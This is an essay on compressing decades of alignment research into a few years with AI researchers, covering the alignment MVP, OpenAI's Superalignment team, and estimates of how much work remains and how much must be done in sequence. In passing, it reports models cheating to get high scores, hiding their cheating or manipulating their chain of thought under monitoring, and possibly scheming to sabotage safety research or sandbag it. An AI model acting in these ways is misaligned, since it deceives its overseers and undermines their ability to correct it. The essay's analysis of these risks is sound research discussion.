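# Compressing Decades of Alignment Research into a Few Years with AI Researchers

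## What it means to compress alignment research

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including those more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Compressing alignment research means making progress in a few years that would take human scientists decades at their present speed. The main proposal for doing this is automated alignment research, in which AI systems do a large part of the work, from running experiments to choosing research directions.

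Research here means finding things out. *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) separates it from what Owen Cotton-Barratt calls direct alignment work, such as auditing one system's training data to make that system behave better. He compares the research to science and the direct work to engineering. Developers need both, but engineers can only apply methods that somebody has already found, and finding them may take decades.

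### Supervising work that people cannot judge

Suppose a company trains an AI system to write software. People rate samples of its code, and training adjusts the system to produce more of what they rate highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works only if people can evaluate the output accurately, a limitation that OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) calls fundamental. People can do this for a ten-line function, but with a program of a hundred thousand lines, they may see that it runs, miss a security hole and give it a high rating. Training then reinforces the hole along with the rest of the code. The system can therefore learn to write code that looks right to the raters, whether or not it is correct. Hiring more raters does not help if none of them can find the hole.

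Scalable oversight means methods that let people judge work they could not judge unaided. OpenAI had early examples by 2022. It trained a model to summarise whole books and had it write chapter summaries as well, which helped evaluators who did not know the book. Another model criticised its own answers in a summarising task, and people who saw the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. The criticisms also helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. These results do not show how many flaws people missed. OpenAI also warned that evaluation with an AI assistant could amplify any subtle bias or weakness in the assistant.

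The problem is still open. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company has placed its main bet on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts. According to the company's evaluations, it can rely on this less and less. Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are better at manipulating what they do write. Paul Christiano (2026), one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

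### Why decades, and why developers may have only years

Alignment research is expected to take decades because much is still unknown and few people work on it. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that there was no known solution to alignment that would keep working however capable systems became, and that it expected some entirely new problems to appear along the way. Pachocki says that his field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. He doubts that people can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the number of full-time researchers on catastrophic risks from AI at about 100 in 2018 and about 600 by 2025.

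None of this establishes how many years of research are needed. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith claims only that building superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human) safely is plausibly a huge amount of difficult work. Someone who thinks current methods are nearly sufficient would expect it to take far less than decades.

Developers' own forecasts leave less time than that. OpenAI said in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It thinks this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, though it does not regard that outcome as inevitable. Pachocki expects jumps in capability over the next few years at least as large as those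 since 2023, and Christiano expects much faster gains within a year or two. All of them are close to the industry (Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he speaks for himself), and their forecasts may prove wrong. Carlsmith worries that AI labour will speed up capability research while alignment research still depends on slow and scarce humans, who then run out of time.

### The alignment MVP

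In 2022 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed building an "alignment MVP" as a smaller goal than fully solving alignment. The term comes from product development, where a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. An alignment MVP is an AI system good enough at alignment research, and trustworthy enough, to help align its more capable successors. People would need to solve only enough of alignment to build the first such system, and would then work with it on the next.

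OpenAI's statement of August 2022, which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, made this the company's plan. The plan depends mainly on the claim that people find it much easier to evaluate alignment research than to produce it, especially when AI systems assist them. If that is true, researchers can spend less time generating research and more time reviewing what AI systems generate. The three also thought that the system could be fairly narrow, with human-level skill only in the relevant fields, and that it would be easier to align than a general-purpose one. They considered language models suitable because the models had learned a good deal about human values from their training text and did not, as they came out of training, pursue goals of their own. Many of the tasks involve language or code, which a model can handle without free access to the internet. Leike also argued that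 alignment had more promising projects than people to pursue them, so a system that could do the work would let organisations turn money and computing power into alignment progress.

Carlsmith later tightened this argument by comparing the MVP route with a "humans-only path", on which people work out how to build an aligned superintelligence without AI labour. Anyone who could do that could also build an alignment MVP, which is no harder, and then use it to finish the job. The MVP route is therefore feasible whenever the humans-only path is, and may be feasible even when that path is not. He sets a high standard for the MVP, which must safely perform all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. People might still check its work, and Carlsmith reserves the term "hand-off" for the stage at which they no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the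 research safe and sound.

The argument ranks two routes without showing that either can be completed in the time available. OpenAI itself acknowledged that the least capable systems that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous unless properly aligned, in which case the MVP would save nothing. Carlsmith thinks an alignment MVP is much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, but he grants that this can be disputed. He also lists ways the effort could fail even with a system that has all the necessary skill. The system might be scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective) and so sabotage the research or hold back its best work. Even if it is harmless, people might fail to tell its good research from its bad.

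An early commenter on the forum version of Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment* thought that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly. The commenter added that doing a great deal of direct work might be the best way to prepare for automating it.

### Superalignment and its end

The proposal became a funded programme in July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. It gave itself four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

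The method had three parts. The team would train the system with scalable oversight, so that the training signal also covered tasks people find hard to evaluate. It would then test the system with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and check whether its techniques caught them. According to a footnote, a solution would count as a success only if it came with evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. That standard is still useful for judging such efforts because it rules out a solution that convinces only its developers.

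The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Four days later, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Jeremy Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to the 20% and OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or a small share at first and the bulk at the end. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources disagreed about when the shortage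 began. Five said it worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start.

The episode is weak evidence about whether anyone can build an automated alignment researcher, because the team published only one paper on having a weaker model control a stronger one and lacked the computing power to get far with its more ambitious ideas. It is stronger evidence about promises of resources, since the promised share of computing power had no schedule attached and was therefore very easy not to deliver.

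### The idea in developers' plans today

The idea continued after the team ended. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI says such a system can also be an alignment researcher. Pachocki's first of three priorities for the company is to build this system and work with it on the alignment problem.

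Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which has experimented during 2026 with automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and refine alignment experiments with little human direction. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) starts from the question of whether AI models, which already help develop their successors, can help alignment researchers in the same way. In August, Anthropic called such automation increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace. The forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) goes further and calls the use of AI to advance safety research the AI companies' main alignment strategy. The description comes from an outsider, but it fits what the two companies have published.

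In 2022, Leike and his co-authors pictured a narrow assistant without goals of its own. OpenAI now plans to use a single kind of automated researcher for both capability and alignment work, and its agents already carry out research tasks that would take a skilled person days. This weakens the original case, because the hope that the first alignment researcher would be easy to align depended on its being narrow.

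OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to aligned recursive self-improvement. Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Transformer reports that Leike remains hopeful and thinks it is "much easier" to build a model that matches people at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, than to align a superhuman system directly. He also concedes that alignment is still in "easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that alignment research can catch up.

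### Four ways to get more research per year

A field can do more research per year by adding researchers, having them think faster or better, or cutting the time they spend waiting for experiments and reviews. Carlsmith's description of human scientists as scarce, slow and dumb next to advanced AI corresponds to the first three. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, describe the process that involves the waiting, in which a researcher proposes a method, runs the experiment, and then has to check that the fix holds in new situations without damaging the model's general abilities.

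These ways cannot replace one another. Extra researchers speed up parallel work, which a manager can divide among many people at once, but not serial work, whose steps must happen in order. With AI, the extra researchers are copies of the same system, and running them takes computing power. Faster thinking shortens serial work, but only the part spent thinking. If a training run takes three weeks and researchers then need a week to interpret it and design the next, thinking ten times as fast cuts the cycle from 28 days to about 22. To cut it much further, they have to shorten the training run itself by using more chips or running smaller experiments. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

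Better thinking is the hardest of the four to quantify. One good idea can make a hundred experiments unnecessary, and there may be problems that no number of ordinary researchers would solve. Genetic enhancement and brain interfaces are mainly meant to improve thinking. Whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does, would provide more researchers and, on fast enough hardware, faster ones.

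### Measuring compression

A current-pace year is the progress that the human field would make in one calendar year without any AI speed-up. The compression factor is the number of current-pace years of progress made per calendar year:

compression factor = current-pace years of progress ÷ calendar years taken

If researchers and their AI systems do alignment research in 3 years that would take 30 at the current pace, the average compression factor is 10. They might do 2 years' worth of that work in the first year, 8 in the second and 20 in the third, and someone who looked only at the first year would think the effort had failed.

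A compression factor needs a date for the "current pace", because a field that grows sixfold in seven years does not have one pace. The factor also measures progress, which is much harder to observe than activity. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, but that ratio measures labour, and the compression factor could be well above or well below 3.

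### The order of a planner's tasks

Anyone planning such an effort first has to estimate how many years of work remain at the current pace and how much of that work has to be done in sequence. Dividing the total years of work by the calendar years available gives the compression factor the plan needs. For example, doing thirty years of work in five requires a factor of 6.

The planner can then sort the research by what limits its speed and calculate how much AI could speed up each kind. It makes sense to delegate research with measurable results first, although, as frmsaul points out, people still have to decide which metrics are worth improving. Research without a clear test has to wait until there are trustworthy ways to check it. All of this takes time and computing power, and after Superalignment a planner would want both promised in writing, with amounts and dates.

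AI researchers may still not speed up alignment research enough. The remaining options would then be to slow capability research for longer or to produce more capable human researchers through enhancement or emulation. Both take long preparation, so planners have to decide whether to start before they know if AI researchers will be enough.

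## Estimating how much work is left and how much must be done in sequence

Several people have tried to estimate how much alignment research remains in total. Work on estimating the length of its longest chain of dependent steps consists of little more than one deliberately simple model and the argument that followed it.

### Olah's scale of difficulty

Discussions of how much work alignment will take often start from a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic. Its horizontal axis runs from easy to hard, with the labels "Trivial", "Steam Engine", "Apollo", "P vs. NP" and "Impossible". (P vs. NP is the open question in computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) Curves show how likely different groups think each level of difficulty is. Anthropic's curve peaks between "Steam Engine" and "Apollo", with a second peak near "Impossible".

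A planner would act differently depending on how hard alignment is. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a forum essay, puts the cost of Apollo at roughly $200 billion in today's money, which its author considers affordable for something as important as alignment. If alignment is as hard as P vs. NP, money would help much less, and he thinks the only rational course would be to enforce a pause before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

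People disagree about what the axis measures. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and he allegedly crashed it into a wall. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* uses his story to argue that even an easy engineering problem can end in disaster if the builder gets only one attempt. One commenter replied that the axis measures total effort, roughly in person-hours, regardless of how people spend them. Another thought that anyone who places alignment near the steam engine already believes today's training and testing methods will keep working up to superintelligence, in which case developers would get more than one attempt.

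Engineers learned steam safety partly from boilers that burst. If alignment researchers can't risk an equivalent accident, they will have to learn such lessons in advance on weaker systems, and an estimate of the remaining work based on the history of the steam engine will be too low.

The amount of work left also depends on which AI system needs to be aligned. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* treats alignment as a process of keeping the best available methods ahead of what the newest systems require, and a more capable model may need a harder method than the last one did. The estimates below are for aligning superintelligence, which would take more work than making next year's coding assistant safe.

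### Counting person-years

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to put numbers on Olah's labels by estimating how many person-years each project took, using research by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. The results are Fermi estimates, rough figures that come from multiplying guessed inputs. The steam engine estimate counts only people who worked mainly on safety, because engineers had useful engines long before they had safe ones. The rocketry estimate counts everything from the rocket equation to the end of the Apollo programme, because the author found safety hard to separate from the rest of the work. The alignment estimate starts in 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*.

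| Work | Person-years | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo, 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 |
| P vs. NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 |
| Alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 |

The alignment row is especially rough. The author asked ChatGPT and Claude several times how much work the field had done, including work by academics and people who spend only part of their time on safety. One estimate from Claude was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years, and one from ChatGPT was 12,000 to 26,000. Most of the gap came from how far each model scaled up the same survey of the field, and he could not find out why they differed. In a footnote, he wonders whether one of them was deliberately giving a poor answer to a question about AI safety. He took the lowest and highest figures from all the estimates and added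 some work on the theory of how models learn.

Transformer counted about 100 full-time researchers in 2018 and 600 in 2025, which provides a partial check on the range. If the number grew by the same percentage each year, the total over those eight years is about 2,300 person-years. The upper part of the range is right only if people outside Transformer's count did most of the work.

The steam figures have problems too. Boiler inspectors account for about two-thirds of that total, at 10,000 to 20,000 person-years. But the accompanying notes give 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, and even 500 would come to 22,500 person-years. Perhaps the number of inspectors reached 500 only towards the end of the period. Planners should treat all of these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

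The author compared alignment with how far the other projects had got after the same amount of effort. Steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years in about 1870. By then engineers had improved the safety valve and physicists knew the first two laws of thermodynamics, but 75–88% of the labour was still to come. At 27,000 person-years the work was complete or almost complete. Rocketry reached the same two totals in 1945 and around 1954, when rockets could fly 200 miles before they crashed and most informed observers would have said a Moon landing was decades or generations away. The author judges that alignment is less advanced than steam safety was at equal effort but more advanced than rocketry was, so he concludes that aligning superintelligence will probably take more work than steam safety and less than Apollo.

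That still leaves a roughly hundredfold gap. His argument that alignment is further along than rocketry was in 1954 is also weak. He notes that stock market investors are betting heavily that people can build and control AGI, whereas hardly anyone in 1954 was planning to put people on rockets. But those investments are mainly evidence of confidence in capability research.

### From "10% done" to years of work

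*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that alignment is about 10% complete, or maybe 20% if we exclude the routine work that AI assistants could soon take over. The author calls this a gut feeling, but is fairly certain that the figure is still below 40%.

He arrived at it by checking which of the dangers Yudkowsky listed in 2022 still applied. Some assumed that programmers would have to write human values into an AI system by hand, which he considers unnecessary with language models. Researchers can also now train small models to lie or sabotage code and practise catching them, well before any such model is a serious threat. But he expects a long and painstaking final stage, as there was in steam safety and Apollo, in which researchers know roughly what to do and spend years reducing the chance of failure.

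If the field has done 10,000 person-years of work (his middle figure) and that is 10% of the job, the whole job will take 100,000 person-years. His extreme figures give totals from 18,000 to 270,000.

A planner can turn the percentage into current-pace years without settling the headcount. Suppose the field has always grown by 20% a year, which is roughly the rate the essay uses. All its work to date then equals six times its latest year's work, because 1 + 1/1.2 + 1/1.2² + … = 6. If a fraction f of the job is complete, then

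current-pace years remaining = 6 × (1 − f) ÷ f

At 10% complete this gives 54 years, and at 20% it gives 24. Finishing in five calendar years would require compressing the work by a factor of about 11 or 5, respectively. The result is very sensitive to the guess, since 5% would give 114 years and 40% only 9. The essay's numbers do imply that alignment needs decades of work at the current pace, but that conclusion is only as reliable as the gut feeling behind them.

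If the field keeps growing by 20% a year, the author calculates that the total work it has done will be about two and a half times as large in five years. That would bring the research to 25% complete if it is 10% complete now, or to 50% if it is 20% complete now. With growth of 50% a year, those figures would be about 40% and 80%. The research would be unfinished in every case, which is one reason the author wants more time as well as more people. The calculation assumes that each additional person-year of work adds the same amount of progress.

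A commenter on *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* objected that a person-year in the 2020s achieves more than one in the 1800s, because results spread faster, tools are better and researchers can run many alignment experiments cheaply. A few people also produce a large share of the important results in science, so strengthening the best researchers could matter more than adding average ones. The commenter thought the error bars would stay huge however carefully anyone modelled the problem. The author replied that he had based the 10% mostly on the past five years, which already include modern tools. This is a fair defence of the percentage, but the comparison with boilers and rockets still treats a Victorian inspector's year as equal to a machine learning researcher's.

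Another claim of "decades" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has shifted its focus from alignment research to policy and communication. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team argues for an international halt to frontier AI development until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. The team writes that reaching that level of understanding and assurance could be extraordinarily difficult, "potentially requiring decades of dedicated research". It gives no calculation there, and it speaks for itself rather than for MIRI as a whole. This is a demanding standard, because researchers would need both methods that work and good evidence that they work. Someone who would accept less assurance should expect the research to take less time.

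### Why the total is not enough

P vs. NP has taken fewer person-years than steam-engine safety did, but nobody expects a government to settle it by hiring 50,000 mathematicians. Very few people can do the work, and a proof may depend on an idea nobody has had yet. The essay concludes that beyond Apollo, Olah's scale measures how much a problem depends on a new way of thinking, rather than how much work it takes.

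He doubts that alignment is a problem of that kind. He expects it to resemble nuclear or aviation safety, where engineers add layers of precautions and patch the holes. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that no single brilliant idea will solve AI safety and that it will take several layers of defence and a lot of infrastructure. Many people can build these layers at once. The essay's author concedes, though, that some necessary theory may be missing, as aviation safety would have been impossible without aerodynamics.

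### Soares's toy model

In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that some alignment research must be done in sequence. He was responding to researchers who said their work did good on balance because it advanced alignment more than it advanced capabilities. He thought this ignored the difference between parallel and serial work, and he used a toy model to explain why. The model's numbers are illustrative, and he said his real picture of the field was more complicated.

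In the model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

- 900 person-years consist of pieces that each take one person 5 years. There are 180 such pieces, so 180 people could complete them all in 5 years.
- 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join in.

Four people can work on the four long pieces at the same time, so the project takes at least 25 years. If each long piece had to wait for the previous one, the minimum would be 100. If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers can finish with a year to spare. Now suppose they can trade 2 of those years for having all 900 years of parallel work done immediately. They would have 24 years left for pieces that take 25, so they would fail. Soares calls this trade "a death sentence", which is correct within the model.

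The result depends heavily on the choice of 26 years. If AGI were 40 years away, losing 2 years would do no harm, and if it were 10 years away, the researchers would fail with or without the trade. Nobody knows the date, so it makes more sense to estimate how much the lost years reduce the chance of success. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The chance of having at least 25 years is then 62.5%. Bringing every date forward by 2 years lowers it to 57.5%. Losing five percentage points is serious when the stakes are this high, but a planner can weigh that loss against benefits.

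The benefits depend on whether other people would have done the parallel work in time anyway. In Soares's more realistic version of the parallel work, 1,800 people work for 10 years, but only 10% of them do the job correctly, and only half the time. That amounts to 900 useful person-years. At the same rate, 600 researchers would do 30 useful person-years annually and need 30 years to finish, so the parallel work would be the bottleneck. The trade would cut the time they need to 25 years and, even after the loss of 2 years, raise their chance of having enough time from 50% to 57.5%, so they should accept it.

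This reversal holds only if the field stays at 600 people. If it grew by 20% a year, it would finish the 900 person-years in about eleven years, and the long pieces would again determine the finishing date. AI researchers would remove the shortage of parallel labour even faster. Soares's claim that serial work is the bottleneck is therefore more plausible for a large field than for a small one, and a planner who expects plenty of AI labour should take it more seriously.

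### Is much of alignment research serial?

Soares draws on the history of mathematics and physics to support the model's assumption that alignment contains long serial pieces. He doubts that anyone could have reached something like Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without a researcher withdrawing for several years to rework the basic concepts. He also thinks that fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation learns enough to see the problem and replace them. A field that has to go through this three times will probably not manage it in five years, however many people join, and he considers even 25 years optimistic.

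He thinks some alignment work is easier to do in parallel. The closer research is to observing how present systems behave, the more easily people can divide it up, and with good tools for seeing inside a model, many researchers could study one artificial mind at once. Work that needs the right concepts first is more serial.

One objection is that Soares's examples all come from theory. Engineering work is much easier to divide, and countries have greatly sped up technology in wartime by putting more people on it. Soares's side replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. Once somebody works that out, many engineers could help. Another objection is that people may not need a complete theory, only practical methods good enough to build an alignment MVP. That approach replaces one long stretch of serial work with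 a series of shorter ones, each of which has to be ready before developers train the next system.

The model also treats every year before AGI as equally useful, but some research can't be done until there are capable AI models to study. For example, people found the visual features inside small, early image-recognition networks hard to interpret, while they could make sense of most of those in later, larger ones. For such research, the years just before AGI matter most, and twenty earlier years would not replace them. Soares accepts that this late period may bring many more researchers and much more money, but he worries that it will last a handful of years at most.

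### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

Soares's second reason for expecting alignment to take many serial years is that alignment researchers "don't stack", meaning that four times as many skilled researchers would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a talented newcomer with original ideas usually starts a new line of research, which adds another attempt at the problem but does little to speed up existing ones.

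This may only reflect how few people were working on the problem, even if the problem itself divided well. One reader with a background in academia guessed that only one pair in 200 to 1,000 competent researchers would share enough of an approach, and get on well enough, to make each other more productive on a new problem. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, so at these odds they probably include no good match. Six hundred researchers form about 180,000 pairs, which would include between 180 and 900 good ones. The odds are one person's guess, and the matching researchers still have to find each other. But if Soares saw researchers' work fail to stack in a small field, that may not reveal much about a large one.

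Christiano doubted that safety research is any harder to do in parallel than other AI research. If he is right, extra labour would speed up both fields by about the same factor and would not change which one finishes first. Soares's argument is strongest if AGI needs no further deep ideas, only larger versions of present methods, while alignment still needs several. The natural test is to compare how much each field's output rose as it grew, but capability researchers also gained enormous amounts of computing power over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of their progress came from extra people.

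Researchers who do not stack can still be worth hiring, as Soares himself recognises, because each gives the field another chance. If each of n independent teams has a probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a hundred teams each have an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. With a thousand teams, success is almost certain. But the teams' chances may not be independent. If there is a 50% chance that every team relies on the same false assumption, and that assumption would make them all fail, no number of teams can raise the overall chance of success above 50%. Copies of a single AI system are particularly likely to share such a mistake. A thousand teams are also no faster than one, except that the luckiest may finish early, and somebody has to recognise which team has the right answer.

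Others have suggested ways to speed up the serial work itself. A research organisation could relieve its theorists of every other task, including cooking and mowing the lawn, and give them experts who answer questions on demand. It could also form small teams with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a good manager. Most of these proposals shorten a long piece of work without splitting it into parts that can be done in parallel. If a theorist spends a third of the time learning background material and tutors halve that, 25 years of work would take about 21, which is a useful gain but far short of what a five-year plan would need.

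### How to recognise a serial problem

Planners can estimate how many steps must be done in sequence, though not from headcount. The simplest way is to ask the people working on a problem to list their next ten tasks and mark those that a competent stranger could start tomorrow. If they mark most of them, the work is largely parallel. If they cannot describe the third task until they know how the second turned out, the work is serial, at least for now.

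Past results are a second kind of evidence. The planner can take a finding the field now relies on, trace the earlier findings it needed, and date each one. A long chain in which each step began only after the previous one ended is a sign of serial work. So is a result that several groups reached independently within a few months, since this suggests that the groups were all waiting for the same earlier discovery and that more people would not have produced the result sooner. It is also a bad sign if the field has repeatedly replaced its basic concepts and had to redo old work.

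If the number of researchers rises sixfold and important results arrive no faster, either the work must be done in sequence or the researchers' efforts are not adding up. A planner can tell which by checking whether groups use each other's findings. If groups ignore or duplicate each other's work, they have a management problem that better coordination might fix. If they build on each other's findings promptly and still progress at the old rate, the work probably has to be done in sequence.

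By these standards, much of today's work on language models looks parallel. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes a field that now has standard experimental methods, shared test suites and code, and many separate subfields, whereas a few years ago people were mostly trying to clear up basic confusions. The best candidate for a long stretch of serial work may be the theory of generalisation that Pachocki says is missing. Nobody can yet list the steps that would lead to it. A planner should also be cautious about judging too early which work is serial, because the results of parallel research may reveal this.

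Even a rough estimate of the longest chain of sequential work gives an upper limit on how much parallel labour can compress the research. Suppose that 54 years of work remain at the current pace and that the longest chain takes 25 years. Unlimited parallel labour could then compress the work by a factor of at most 54 ÷ 25, or about 2.2. To reach a factor of 11, researchers would have to shorten the chain itself, for instance by thinking faster, or find a route to safe AI that avoids it.

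## Sorting research by what limits its speed

A chain of dependent steps can be slow for several reasons. A theorist may need a year to find the right concept. An experimenter may spend most of a year waiting for training runs. A team may have plenty of results but be stuck because nobody can tell which are right. AI researchers would help in these cases by very different amounts, so a planner needs to know which kind of delay a problem involves.

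### Four questions to ask about a problem

1. **How do people check a result?** They might read off a number, run an experiment and interpret it, check a proof, or simply think and argue about it.
2. **How long does one test take?** The clock should run from the moment somebody has an idea until they know whether it worked, so it includes the time spent interpreting the result.
3. **How much computing power does a test need?** If each test uses a tenth of an organisation's chips, only ten can run at once, however many researchers it has.
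4. **Is the aim itself clear?** If it is, two competent researchers who have never met should agree on what would count as success.

It is easy to skip the last question when a project already has a number attached to it.

Most real problems have parts that are limited by different things, so the planner has to split them up. Suppose a company wants to make a model less deceptive. It first has to decide what counts as deception, such as whether a model deceives a user by leaving out an inconvenient fact, and then build a test for it. Researchers can then look for training methods that improve the score, check whether the improvement carries over to situations outside the test, and apply the best method to the company's next model. AI agents could try training methods very quickly, but if the definition of deception is wrong, much of that work will go to waste.

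The table applies the questions to seven problems. Research is empirical if people check it mainly by experiment, formal if they check it by proof, and conceptual if they have to rely on judgement about arguments and aims. The times and amounts of computing power are rough guesses for a large AI developer.

| Problem | How people check a result | Time for one test | Computing power | Is the aim clear? | Main limit on speed |
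|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a coding model cheat less often on its tests (empirical, with a metric) | Count the cheating on a fixed set of tasks | Hours to days | Small to moderate | Yes, once people trust the count | Computing power and the supply of ideas |
| Find out whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere (empirical) | Run experiments and interpret them | Days | Small | Mostly | Designing and interpreting experiments |
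| Find out whether different pre-training data makes scheming less likely (empirical) | Train several models and look for scheming | Weeks to months | Very large | Yes, but scheming is hard to detect | Training time and computing power |
| Prove that an AI agent never deletes a file without permission (formal) | Have a computer check the proof | Minutes to hours | Small | The theorem is exact but may not capture the aim | Stating the right theorem |
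| Design a test for deception (conceptual) | Judge what the test measures, and try it on models trained to deceive | Weeks | Moderate | Only partly | Judgement |
| Decide whether the evidence shows that the next model is safe to release (conceptual) | Have experts argue about it | No decisive test | Very small | Only partly, since people disagree about acceptable risk | Judgement |
| Remove tasks that reward cheating from one model's training (direct work) | Review samples and watch how the model behaves | Days to weeks | Moderate | Mostly | The amount of material to review |

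Three of these problems are empirical, but testing pre-training data (the text a model learns from in its first and largest training run) could take fifty times as long as testing a small change made afterwards. Carlsmith thinks alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments. He says this could change quickly if ordinary pre-training produced scheming models, because researchers would then have to experiment with pre-training itself.

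A problem can also change type. Carlsmith points out that some ideas about deceptive AI and scalable oversight were purely theoretical until models became capable enough to test them on. The sorting is therefore worth repeating whenever a much more capable model becomes available.

### Carlsmith's distinction

Carlsmith's 2025 essay sorts research by the first of the four questions, how people check it. What he calls "number go up" research is the easiest to check because it has a precise measure of success, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. "Normal science" is harder to check. Biologists, for example, have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether an explanation fits the rest of the data, but they can always run another experiment. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this category because mathematicians have reliable ways of checking proofs.

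In conceptual research, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and they have to act on it before they can find out whether it is right. His clearest examples are philosophy and futurism. A forecast about 2040 will eventually turn out right or wrong, but too late for someone who has to rely on it in 2027.

The distinction depends on how the research can be checked, not on how much original thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check it with mathematics and observations. By the same standard, he counts two recent alignment findings as empirical. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on insecure code become misaligned in other ways. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that training a model not to express bad intentions in its chain of thought hid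 its cheating without removing it. Conceptual alignment research includes early proposals for scalable oversight, attempts to define agency, and arguments about which dangers to expect.

This matters for automation because developers can train an AI system on any judgement they can make reliably. Even without such training, they can see when the system fails and try to fix it. Experts in the empirical sciences have a good record of agreeing on what is true, whereas disagreements in philosophy and politics tend to persist. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research. He thinks alignment researchers are even better placed than neuroscientists, since they can inspect any part of a model and rerun experiments at computer speed. He is less sure that conceptual research will be much harder to automate. To him, current models already seem decent at philosophy,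 and philosophers never have to wait for a training run before taking their next step.

One reader of the essay objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking much more than this suggests. The reader had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals and found two figures, about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Both measurements were repeatable, but the reader thought one of them rested on a false assumption and did not measure reabsorption at all. More experiments would not have revealed this to someone who never questioned what the experiment measured.

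Carlsmith replied that scientists can test the explanation once somebody suggests it, which is what his distinction is about. The reader was not satisfied. People can usually confirm a flaw that an AI system points out in a paper, but they cannot confirm its report that a paper has no flaws. This limits how quickly anyone can check empirical research. A planner can partly measure this limit by planting errors in good papers and counting how many the system finds, though this only covers the kinds of error that people know how to plant.

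### Using empirical research to automate conceptual research

Carlsmith does not think developers have to automate both kinds of research at once. AI systems could first do a huge amount of empirical research, much of it on better ways to check conceptual research. He suggests several experiments:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Then see whether physicists who do not know string theory can use the model to reproduce those results.
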